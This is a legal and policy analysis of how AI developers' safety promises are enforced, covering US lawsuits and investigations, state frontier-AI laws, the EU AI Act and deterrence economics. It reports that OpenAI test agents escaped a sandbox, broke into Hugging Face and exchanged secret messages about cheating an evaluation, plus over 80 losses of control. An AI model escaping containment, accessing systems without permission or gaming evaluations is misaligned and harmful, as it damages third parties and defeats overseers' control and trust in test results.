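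Government contracts offer a more direct way to enforce a promise. An agency could require an outside audit in a contract and cancel the contract if the developer did not arrange one. If the developer falsely certified that it had, the government could sue under the False Claims Act for three times its losses. Employees can bring these cases on the government's behalf and keep part of the money, which gives them a reason to report a breach. In 2022 the rocket maker Aerojet Rocketdyne paid $9 million to settle a former employee's claim that it had misrepresented its cybersecurity to federal agencies. However, this approach works only on companies that want the government's business.

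### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model, according to City & State PA (2026). Agents running on the models escaped an isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face. An independent review found that they also exchanged more than 70,000 secret messages about how to cheat in the evaluation (California Political Review, *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law*, 2026).

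Hugging Face confirmed that the agents were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test and had accessed five customer datasets, according to *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng* in the Vietnamese newspaper Sài Gòn Giải Phóng. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July and says it did not know it had lost control of the agents until Hugging Face told it about the attack.

The breach happened more than two months before the accord, so it cannot have violated that promise. A deception case would have to rest on OpenAI's earlier statements about how it tested its models. The breach is still a good test of existing law because OpenAI admits that its agents carried it out.

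| Date in 2026 | Who acted | Action | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | Attorney general of Alabama | Subpoenaed OpenAI | Investigation |
| August | Attorneys general of 15 states | Demanded answers from OpenAI | Request for information |
| 29 September | Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology | Sued OpenAI | Private lawsuit |
| Late September | Attorney general of California | Subpoenaed OpenAI | Investigation |
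| 14 October | FTC | Demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic | Investigation |
| 16 November | Attorney general of California | Sued OpenAI | State lawsuit |

None of these is a sanction, meaning a fine, damages or a court order that changes how OpenAI tests its models. An investigator can compel a company to hand over documents, and answering takes time and expensive lawyers. But an investigation can end without a case, and a lawsuit contains only allegations until a court rules or the parties settle. By mid-November, four months after the breach, no court or agency appears to have imposed a sanction.

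### The federal and state investigations

The FTC confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over risks to consumers. It opened the investigation in the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. The next day, Keith (2026) noted in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* that the agency had not said whether it had found any violation.

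Two weeks later the FTC sent both companies civil investigative demands, which are similar to subpoenas (CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). It wanted some of their marketing materials as well as documents about security incidents and safeguards, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. This suggests that it is comparing what the companies told the public with what they did, as it would in a deception case. The FTC can also pursue unfair practices, meaning those that cause substantial harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that outweighs any benefits. An unfairness case might suit the Hugging Face breach better, since it would not require a broken promise.

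The agency has investigated OpenAI before. In July 2023 it demanded records about data security and about false statements that ChatGPT made about people. It has not announced any case as a result.

State officials have similar powers. Kanchwala reports in *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test* that Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, is investigating whether OpenAI's safety controls and oversight violated the state's consumer protection law. Eight states sued OpenAI in October over ChatGPT's effects on children and adults. Florida had already sued, accusing the company of falsely assuring users that ChatGPT was safe.

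Florida's deception law allows penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, according to OpenClassActions' *Florida Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT*. Unlike the FTC, the state can seek a penalty for a company's first broken promise, without an earlier order. The objection to Chilson's argument is therefore much weaker when state attorneys general enforce the law.

### The nonprofit's hacking suit

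Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on the day of the accord. It accuses the company of violating California's computer-crime law, which prohibits accessing computers "knowingly and without permission". The law applies whether or not a company promised to control its agents.

A California law in force since January 2026 prevents OpenAI, like any company that developed or used an AI system, from arguing in its defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm" (Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026)). But LASST still has to prove that OpenAI acted knowingly. It argues that OpenAI's staff either knew what was happening or deliberately avoided finding out. As evidence, it cites the company's decisions to switch off safeguards against hacking and to give agents tasks they could not solve as intended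 (Lotz's *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (2026)). A judge could find those decisions careless without finding that anyone at OpenAI knew the agents would break into another company.

LASST must also show that it has a right to sue, since the agents did not hack LASST itself. Hugging Face would be the obvious plaintiff, but it indicated that it would not take legal action, and Nvidia then agreed to buy it. Tyler Whitmer, LASST's founder, decided that "somebody" had to sue. He is using California's unfair competition law, which requires private plaintiffs to have lost money or property. He argues that LASST meets this requirement because it had to divert staff and resources to deal with the incident. The state's supreme court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, so this one has some chance. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without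 merit".

LASST is asking for an injunction that would, in part, bar OpenAI from knowingly accessing computers without authorisation. The law already forbids this, but under the injunction OpenAI could be held in contempt of court if it did so again. Whitmer hopes that risk would make developers change how they test.

Prosecutors can use the same computer-crime law, and there is a similar federal law, but no prosecutor appears to have charged OpenAI or its staff over the breach. They would have to prove knowledge or intent beyond reasonable doubt. Florida has a criminal investigation, but it began after prosecutors read chat logs and is not about Hugging Face (Florida Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First Nation State Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*).

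### California's case against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has brought the case that comes closest to enforcing a safety promise. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs, in the weeks before the attack, that agents had escaped, and that it failed to follow its own internal policies. The complaint calls OpenAI's assurances misleading and its testing a public nuisance, meaning an activity that endangers the community at large.

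OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. It had made only 27 of these incidents public, according to an NBC report that Sài Gòn Giải Phóng summarises. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that these are losses of control that OpenAI itself reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The difference between the two numbers shows that an official with a subpoena can learn more than researchers who work from company documents.

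Even Bonta did not get everything he wanted from OpenAI, which he says answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office and been transparent about the incidents. Its spokesperson said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has found (Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026)). Being singled out would be a weak defence to the deception claim, because other companies' problems do not make OpenAI's statements about its own testing true. The argument might help OpenAI more when a judge decides whether the testing was unreasonable.

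Bonta wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices, make it give up profits from the alleged misconduct, and impose a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If the court counted 80 incidents against each of the two named defendants, the penalty would be $400,000. It could be far higher if the court counted misleading statements instead. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. Those penalties were based on a count of individual marketing materials. The court threw out further penalties for sales conversations because there was no evidence of what the company's staff had said.

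California also has a more specific promise from OpenAI. In 2025 the company needed Bonta's clearance to restructure, and it signed a binding agreement with him that included security commitments. One was to have an internal committee review each model's safety and security, according to a Politico report summarised in Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). As with a CFIUS agreement, officials got an enforceable promise because the company needed something from them. The November suit alleges unfair competition and public nuisance, not breach of that agreement. If the agreement covers models still in testing and the committee never reviewed the ones that escaped, Bonta could accuse OpenAI of breaking a much clearer promise than its general assurances about safety.

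## Laws with penalties: US states and the European Union

California's SB 53, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 can all penalise a developer for breaking its own safety policy. The European Union's AI Act goes further and lets officials judge whether a developer has done enough to reduce its models' risks. By December 2026 none of the four laws appears to have led to a fine against a frontier developer, partly because two of the state laws had not taken effect.

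### Three state laws from one template

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year after he vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). New York amended its own law in March 2026 to match California's more closely, and Illinois followed the same template in July.

All three laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in Biden's executive order, and count any later fine-tuning towards the total. Their main duties fall on "large frontier developers", companies that train such models and, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

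The table draws on the California statute in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the amended New York text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with safety policies and audits from 1 January 2028 |
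| Publish a safety policy and follow it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a report with each new model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
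| Who can sue for the main penalties | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, a developer in any of the three states must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

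Smaller developers of frontier models must also publish basic facts about their models and report critical incidents. But the penalty clauses in all three laws apply only to large developers, so a start-up with $400 million in revenue would not owe the penalties in the table if it failed to report an incident. A prosecutor might still pursue it under a broader law, such as California's unfair competition law.

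Members of the public cannot sue over breaches of the New York or Illinois laws. California's law is less explicit about this, but only the attorney general can seek its penalties. It does let safety staff sue an employer that retaliates against them for reporting a danger, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini notes. These employees matter to enforcement because they may be the only people outside management who know that a company has ignored its policy.

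### How SB 53 makes a promise binding

SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety policy, which the statute calls a frontier AI framework. The requirement to comply makes the policy legally binding.

Suppose a developer's policy promises that, before release, outside experts will test any model that can plan a cyberattack. If the developer had skipped the test in 2025, an official suing over it would have had to show that the broken promise deceived consumers. Since January 2026, California's attorney general can sue because the developer did not follow its policy.

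SB 53 also sets a deadline for model reports, which the Seoul commitments did not. A developer must publish a report by the day it deploys a new frontier model, and a large developer must include summaries of its risk assessments and their results. A three-week delay like Google's with the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro would probably now be a violation if the model was above the computing threshold. Google could argue again that the release was experimental, because the law exempts access given "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating" a model. That argument would be difficult to make if millions of people were using the model for ordinary work.

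The developer still writes the policy. The policy must cover ten subjects, including how the company sets risk thresholds, uses outside testers and handles dangers from models it uses internally. The statute requires the company only to say how it "approaches" these subjects, so a company could arguably comply by writing that it seldom uses outside testers. New York's law is a little firmer, requiring the policy to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject. Neither state sets a maximum level of risk for a model.

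A developer can also change its policy without official approval, and SB 53 binds it only to the policy in force. The developer has 30 days to publish a material change and its reasons. The statute does not settle what happens if a company changes its policy on 1 March, releases a model under the new terms on 2 March, and publishes the change on 30 March. The attorney general could argue that the old policy bound the company until it published the new one, or that leaving the old one on its website misled the public. But a company that publishes its weaker policy first and releases the model the next day appears to be safe from both arguments.

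### The accusation over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026. The Midas Project, the watchdog that had noticed Anthropic's missing White House commitments a year earlier, soon accused OpenAI of violating SB 53, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). Fortune called the dispute a possible first test of the law.

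OpenAI rated the model "high" for cybersecurity risk, its first model to reach that level. The Midas Project alleges that under OpenAI's safety policy, this rating alone required extra safeguards against the model acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI did not appear to have them in place.

OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. It read the policy as requiring those safeguards only when high cyber risk came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It had explained this reading in a safety report published with the model. Its tests had found no such autonomy, and its Safety Advisory Group agreed. But OpenAI acknowledged that the policy's wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, so it relied on substitute tests.

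The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, did not find the policy ambiguous. He thought that if OpenAI meant something else, it should have updated the policy before the release.

Good faith might not protect OpenAI if its reading is wrong, because SB 53 excuses false statements made in good faith and on reasonable grounds, but not failures to follow a policy. If OpenAI's reading is right, the attorney general would have to challenge the substitute tests, and a court might hesitate to overrule the company's experts on a question that nobody knows how to measure. The size of any penalty is also uncertain, because the law does not specify whether releasing a model without the promised safeguards is one violation or a new one every day.

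The attorney general's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny an investigation. It does not appear to have brought a case over the release since then. Rob Bonta's November 2026 suit concerns OpenAI's testing of experimental models.

Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged breach especially embarrassing because SB 53 only requires a company to adopt a plan of its choice, follow it and tell the truth about it. But SB 53 has an advantage over the Seoul commitments, because a California judge could rule on the alleged breach if Bonta brought a case. Nobody had the authority to decide who was right when members of the British Parliament accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments.

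### Incidents that fall outside the definition

The incident-reporting duty looks demanding, especially in New York and Illinois, where a developer has 72 hours from learning enough to reasonably believe that a critical safety incident has happened. The definition of such an incident is narrow, though. It covers:

- access to or theft of a model's weights that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident
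- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face probably does not fit the first three, since no deaths, injuries or losses on that scale have been reported. It might fit the fourth, because the agents exchanged secret messages about cheating and the test was designed to measure hacking rather than deception of OpenAI. Bonta would still have to show that this behaviour revealed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report most of the 80-odd losses of control it later admitted to investigators.

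California's legislators narrowed the bill while considering it. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, amendments limited some categories of incident to those that actually cause harm and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. The first change excludes near misses in those categories, even though a near miss is often the best warning officials could get, because they can still act on it.

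The public will learn little from the reports that do arrive. SB 53 exempts them from the state's public records law. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly report that combines the incidents and omits the companies' names. There are good reasons to keep some details secret, such as how an attacker got into a system, but outsiders will not be able to tell which developer has the most incidents.

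### How the penalties shrank

The same California amendments reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. New York cut its own maximums by nine tenths, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A first violation there can now cost a developer $1 million instead of $10 million, and a later one $3 million instead of $30 million. Anthropic's reported 2025 revenue averages about $1 million every two hours. Developers may still fear the bad publicity and legal costs of a lawsuit more than the penalty.

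New York also dropped the most important duty in its bill. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amended law does not. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes Governor Kathy Hochul's complaint that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She had a point, because "unreasonable risk" is almost as hard to define as "robust" controls. But the state could have defined the phrase more precisely, or asked an agency to do so.

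In return, New York got a stronger supervisor than California has. The new office in its Department of Financial Services can write rules and consider additional reporting requirements. After a hearing, it can also fine a large developer $1,000 a day for operating in the state without filing a statement of its owners and contacts. Developers each pay a proportionate share of the office's costs, which should make it easier to hire staff, although a state salary will not match what the companies pay the same experts. California's Office of Emergency Services receives and reviews reports, but SB 53 does not give it the power to demand more documents or order a change.

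No official in any of the three states can use these laws to stop the release of a dangerous model. If a developer's policy forbids the release, an attorney general might ask a court for an order under another law, but the frontier laws provide only penalties after a breach.

### Illinois and the outside auditor

California and New York have no clear mechanism yet for checking that a developer follows its policy, according to the law firm Akerman. On 6 July 2026, Illinois's governor, J.B. Pritzker, signed the first American law to require outside audits of frontier developers. From 2028, each large developer must hire an auditor every year.

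Illinois's rules fill some of the gaps in the White House accord. The auditor must know about the safety of frontier models, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor must describe any material departure from the law's requirements, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. Unlike the accord, an earlier draft of SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also set a penalty for a large developer that has no audit.

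The law still has weaknesses. The developer chooses the auditor and removes whatever it considers sensitive from the report before sending it to officials, though it has to justify the removals. Unlike the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in finance, the law does not expressly stop an audit firm from selling consulting services to the developer it audits, though a court might count those sales as a prohibited financial interest. The auditor mainly checks whether the developer has followed its own policy. Akerman compares the law to securities regulation, which makes companies disclose their risks and leaves buyers to judge them. That approach works less well for AI, because if an AI agent hacks a hospital, the patients may never have bought anything from the agent's developer.

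### The EU AI Act and its voluntary code

The AI Act applies to any developer that offers a model in the European Union, wherever it is based. Since 2 August 2025, developers of "general-purpose AI models", such as those behind ChatGPT, have had to keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on the models, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of their training data.

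Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. The developer must evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model from theft, and report serious incidents without undue delay. The duty to reduce risks differs from anything in SB 53 because a developer can breach it while fully following its own policy.

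The instruction to "assess and mitigate" risks is vague, so the act provides for a more detailed code of practice. Independent experts drafted the code after consulting companies, researchers and civil society groups, and the European Commission, the EU's executive body, published it on 10 July 2025. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. It calls for developers to define unacceptable levels of risk, send the Commission a report on each model, and usually bring in outside evaluators. It also sets specific deadlines where the act says "without undue delay", such as five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

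Signing the code is voluntary, but a developer that declines must still meet the act's duties, including evaluating its model. Companies that sign can point to the code to show that they comply. Those that don't must show the Commission that they comply by other adequate means, and the Commission has warned that it may send them more requests for information.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the first signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to demonstrate compliance on transparency and copyright in its own way. Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the act. If the code does go beyond the act, Meta avoided commitments that the law does not contain and gave up only a convenient way of proving compliance. Meta is still as exposed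 to fines as the signatories.

This is a statutory backstop, a law that gives force to an otherwise voluntary text. The 2023 White House commitments had none, so a company that broke them was in the same legal position as one that had never signed. But a company that ignores the European code still has to comply with the act. The backstop may also explain why so many companies accepted a code much more detailed than anything they had signed in Washington or Seoul.

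### What the European Commission can do

The Commission could not enforce these duties in their first year. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to take four steps:

1. Demand documents and information from a developer.
2. Evaluate a model itself or through outside experts, with access to the model and even its source code.
3. Request that the developer comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
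4. Impose a fine of up to 3 per cent of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Although the third step is called a request, a developer that ignores it can be fined. So can one that gives incomplete or misleading answers under the first step or denies access under the second. The €15 million figure applies only to companies with less than €500 million in turnover. For a company with Anthropic's reported 2025 revenue, 3 per cent would be $138 million, or 138 times the most California can seek for a single violation.

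The act also lets the Commission open a "structured dialogue" with the developer of a model with systemic risk before requesting measures. If the developer offers to take precautions, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. The developer has some say over its obligations, as in a voluntary commitment, but cannot drop them at will.

The Commission usually starts with a binding request for information, which does not mean it has found a violation. Before imposing a fine, officials have to read the answers, may have to test the model, and must give the developer a chance to defend itself. The developer can then appeal to the EU's Court of Justice. By December 2026, four months after its enforcement powers began, the Commission appears not to have fined any developer of a general-purpose model.

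The Commission's record with social media suggests that fining an AI developer could take years. It opened proceedings against X, Elon Musk's social network, under the Digital Services Act in December 2023 and announced its first fine, €120 million, two years later. A developer might replace the model under investigation several times before a decision, though the Commission could still fine the developer for the earlier breach.

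Staffing is another constraint. The European AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, had roughly 125 employees in 2025, and they also worked on research, innovation and international policy. The office needs people who can tell whether a company's tests would reveal that a model is good at hacking, and those people can earn much more at the companies it supervises. The office can hire outside evaluators, although developers can hire them too.

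Models on the European market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The grace period gives developers time to document old models, but the Commission must wait longer to act on some of them. Political pressure could delay enforcement further. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs against countries whose digital rules he thought discriminated against American technology companies. The Commission insists that its rules are not negotiable, but a large fine on an American developer could lead to tariffs on European exporters that have nothing to do with AI.

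### The order against state AI laws

American state laws face a different threat, preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. On 11 December 2025, Trump signed an order aimed at limiting state regulation of AI. He directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered too burdensome. He also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with such laws, and asked communications and consumer-protection regulators to consider federal standards that might displace state ones.

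A president cannot repeal a state law, so the task force has to persuade a court that the law conflicts with a federal statute or the Constitution. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act later that month. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* called the act the first major state AI law to pass despite the order.

The Justice Department's best-known intervention was against a different kind of law, a 2024 Colorado act that required companies to take reasonable care to prevent AI systems from discriminating when they help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. Trump singled out the act in his order, claiming that it might force AI models to produce false results. In April 2026 xAI sued to block the law, and the Justice Department joined the suit on xAI's side. The department argued that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection because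 it made companies guard against unintended discrimination while exempting efforts to increase diversity.

Colorado's law carried penalties but never took effect. The state had already postponed it from February to June 2026, and in May legislators replaced it with a narrower one. The federal government was not solely responsible. Governor Jared Polis had asked for changes when he signed the original in 2024, and businesses had lobbied against it since.

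The equal protection argument would not work against SB 53, which does not concern discrimination. Opponents could argue that state laws burden commerce between states, but that argument became harder to make in 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld a California law on the treatment of pigs even though most of the affected farms were in other states. A challenge under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make companies speak, might be stronger. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that California probably could not make social media companies report on how they moderate hate speech and misinformation. The state would reply that a report on whether a model can help build a weapon is closer to a product safety warning than to an opinion on a political controversy.

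Congress could preempt the state laws much more securely, but it has repeatedly declined. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, and an attempt to put similar language into the annual defence bill failed that December. The White House asked Congress again in its March 2026 legislative framework. By December 2026 Congress had passed no law displacing the three frontier statutes, and the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act were still divided over how far their bill should displace them. California's SB 53 states that it does not apply where federal law preempts it. It also does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a developer's contract with the federal government, so a federal agency might be able to override part of it through a contract, without Congress acting.

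### The case for one national rule

A developer does not make a separate model for Illinois. If Illinois requires a safeguard, the company will probably adopt it for the whole country, and the Illinois legislature will have decided how people in Texas can use AI. The argument for leaving such decisions to Congress, which represents people in every state, becomes stronger as more states write rules, because a developer would have to meet the strictest requirement on every subject.

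Separate state laws also require separate reports. Under the deadlines described in Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), a large developer that discovers a critical incident on 1 March 2027 would have to report it to officials in New York and Illinois by 4 March and in California by 16 March. That is a small burden for Google, but a more serious problem would arise if three attorneys general sued over different interpretations of one sentence in the same safety policy. State emergency offices also generally lack the access that federal officials have to classified information about foreign hackers and weapons programmes.

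However, the existing frontier laws are similar enough that they hardly form a patchwork. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that they share the same core template. All three also let a developer meet the incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent federal rule, once the state has recognised one. Illinois accepts a federal regime only if it includes comparable outside audits. There is currently no such federal rule, but if there were, a developer could deal mainly with the federal government under the existing state laws.

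States can also test ideas before Congress adopts them. Illinois's audits will show whether there are enough qualified auditors and what they find, and other legislatures can then decide whether to copy the requirement. A national law prohibiting stricter state rules would have prevented this.

If Congress passed a law at least as demanding as the three state laws, with an agency to enforce it, developers would have one set of duties and people in the other 47 states would have the same protection. If the law displaced the state laws without replacing their duties, developers' safety policies would mostly be voluntary again. When he signed SB 315, Pritzker said Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation" but had been unwilling, according to the Springfield Business Journal. As a compromise, Congress could make the federal law a minimum that states can exceed, which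 is roughly what Lori Trahan wants for the FRONTIER Act. That would keep the states' stricter rules in force, but developers would lose some of the uniformity they are asking for.

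## Whether soft instruments can bind developers in practice

No fines are known under the state laws or the EU AI Act, so developers that held back before December 2026 mostly did so for other reasons, such as their own judgement, concern for their reputation, or fear of what a government might do next. Defenders of soft instruments think these motives can make a company keep its promises, while critics expect them to fail whenever breaking a promise is profitable enough.

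### Speed, and what lawmakers borrow

Soft instruments are quick. The 2023 White House commitments took months and the 2026 accord about a week. By contrast, the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 but could not fine the developer of a general-purpose model until August 2026. ChatGPT did not exist when the Commission wrote its proposal, so negotiators had to add rules for general-purpose models later.

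Soft instruments should also be easy to update as models change, but the White House made no general update to the 2023 commitments, and companies often loosened their own safety policies when they revised them. The European Union instead stays flexible by leaving the details to a code of practice that experts can revise.

Lawmakers borrow from voluntary practice. Anthropic published the first safety policy in September 2023, and two years later California required every large developer to publish one and follow it. Developers could hardly call this impossible, since several were already doing it. But California also let each company choose its own thresholds, as the voluntary policies had, so the companies' practice may have limited what legislators asked for.

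Critics also fear that pledges delay legislation. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, cite Givel, who used once-confidential documents to argue that the American chemical industry's safety programme was a publicity effort to stave off regulation. Nobody has published comparable documents about AI. Congress's inaction on AI does not prove that the pledges delayed legislation, because Congress also failed to pass bills on personal data, where companies had made the White House no comparable set of promises.

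### The gain from breaking a promise

Suppose two developers each promise to spend a month testing every new model. If both keep the promise, both benefit from the public's trust in AI. If only one does, it loses a month of sales to the other, which still enjoys some of that trust. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, points out that a firm's failure to self-regulate often hurts the whole industry, not just that firm. Each company therefore has a reason to free ride, leaving the expensive precautions to its competitors.

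A penalty can change this. In the standard economic account, which Gary Becker applied to crime in 1968, a penalty deters a company that cares only about money if

p × F > G

where p is the chance that someone detects the breach and imposes the penalty, F is what the penalty costs the company, and G is what the company gains from the breach.

A hypothetical developer has revenue of $10 billion a year. If it skips a promised test, it can launch a model a month early and earn an extra $50 million. In this example, there is a 20 per cent chance that an authority finds out and imposes whatever fine the law allows.

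| Penalty | Cost if imposed | Expected cost | Gain from breach | Does it deter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine | $0 | $0 | $50 million | No |
| Fixed fine | $1 million | $0.2 million | $50 million | No |
| 3 per cent of turnover | $300 million | $60 million | $50 million | Yes |

The $1 million fine would not deter the breach even if the developer were certain to pay it, because it is only 2 per cent of the gain. At a 20 per cent chance of detection, the authority would have to count more than 250 separate violations to make the breach unprofitable. The fine of 3 per cent is a deterrent, but only while the chance of paying it stays above 16.7 per cent. If a shortage of staff cut that chance to 10 per cent, the expected cost would be $30 million and the breach would be profitable again. The example also assumes the maximum fine, and officials may settle for less, so the laws it resembles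 may deter less than it suggests.

Reputation adds a second cost. If R is the profit the developer loses when customers hear about the breach, and q is the chance that they hear about it, the condition becomes

p × F + q × R > G

If R is $200 million and q is 20 per cent, the expected loss of reputation is $40 million, which is not enough on its own to deter the developer from breaking its promise. The fixed fine raises the total to only $40.2 million, still too little, while the turnover fine raises it to $100 million, which is enough. Without any fine, reputation would deter the developer only if exposure cost it more than $250 million, or 2.5 per cent of a year's revenue. So a voluntary commitment can bind a company whose customers care enough about broken promises.

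A small fine may also deter developers more than its size suggests, because officials investigating a breach can demand documents that reporters never see. If such investigations raised the chance of exposure from 20 to 30 per cent, the expected reputational loss would rise to $60 million, and the developer would do better to run the test.

All of this requires a breach to detect. A company that promised only "robust" controls, or withdrew its promise the week before, can keep p close to zero whatever the fine. The calculation also treats a company as a single person who knows the odds. Managers have to guess the odds, and a fine that arrives four years later may fall on their successors. Some managers keep promises because they think they should or fear causing a disaster. A fine just above the company's gain may be far smaller than the harm to others, but the company might be unable to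 pay a fine as large as the harm. An order blocking the release avoids this last problem because it removes the gain directly.

### Customers, employees and insurers

Most customers cannot easily punish a developer for breaking a safety promise. A bank that buys a coding model soon learns how well it writes code, but not whether the developer tested its ability to help someone make biological weapons. Many of the people such a model could harm are not customers.

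Employees know much more, and a developer cannot quickly replace its best researchers. The resignation of one Anthropic researcher in September 2026 helped start negotiations in the Senate. But employees often own shares in the company and may side with its managers. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman for not being candid with it. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless he returned, and the board reinstated him within days.

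Insurers can charge a careless company more, or refuse to cover it. This works best where insurers can tell what careful conduct looks like, as in nuclear power, where they can consult an industry body's standards. No equivalent exists for frontier AI, and an insurer that cannot estimate the chance of a catastrophe may exclude it from the policy, in which case the developer would pay no more for being careless.

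### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

For more than 25 years, researchers have studied Responsible Care, a voluntary chemical industry programme without penalties. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and over the decade the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent. The industry's main trade association responded by launching Responsible Care in October 1989 and requiring every member to join. The programme consisted of ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices in all.

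The codes told companies what to set up but not what results to achieve. One called for "ongoing reduction" of waste without giving an amount. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) notes that a company could have complied by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed itself once a year, and its chief executive signed the findings. A member of the association's board called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members, but it had never expelled one for failing to meet the requirements.

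King and Lenox compared members with non-members using the pollution reports that factories must file with the Environmental Protection Agency. Their data covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each facility's emissions with the amount expected for its size and branch of the industry.

Companies that polluted more than others in their sector were more likely to join. Membership offered them advice and some protection from criticism. In the main comparison, members improved more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant, so they were cautious about claiming the programme had done harm. They were more confident that it had not made members improve faster.

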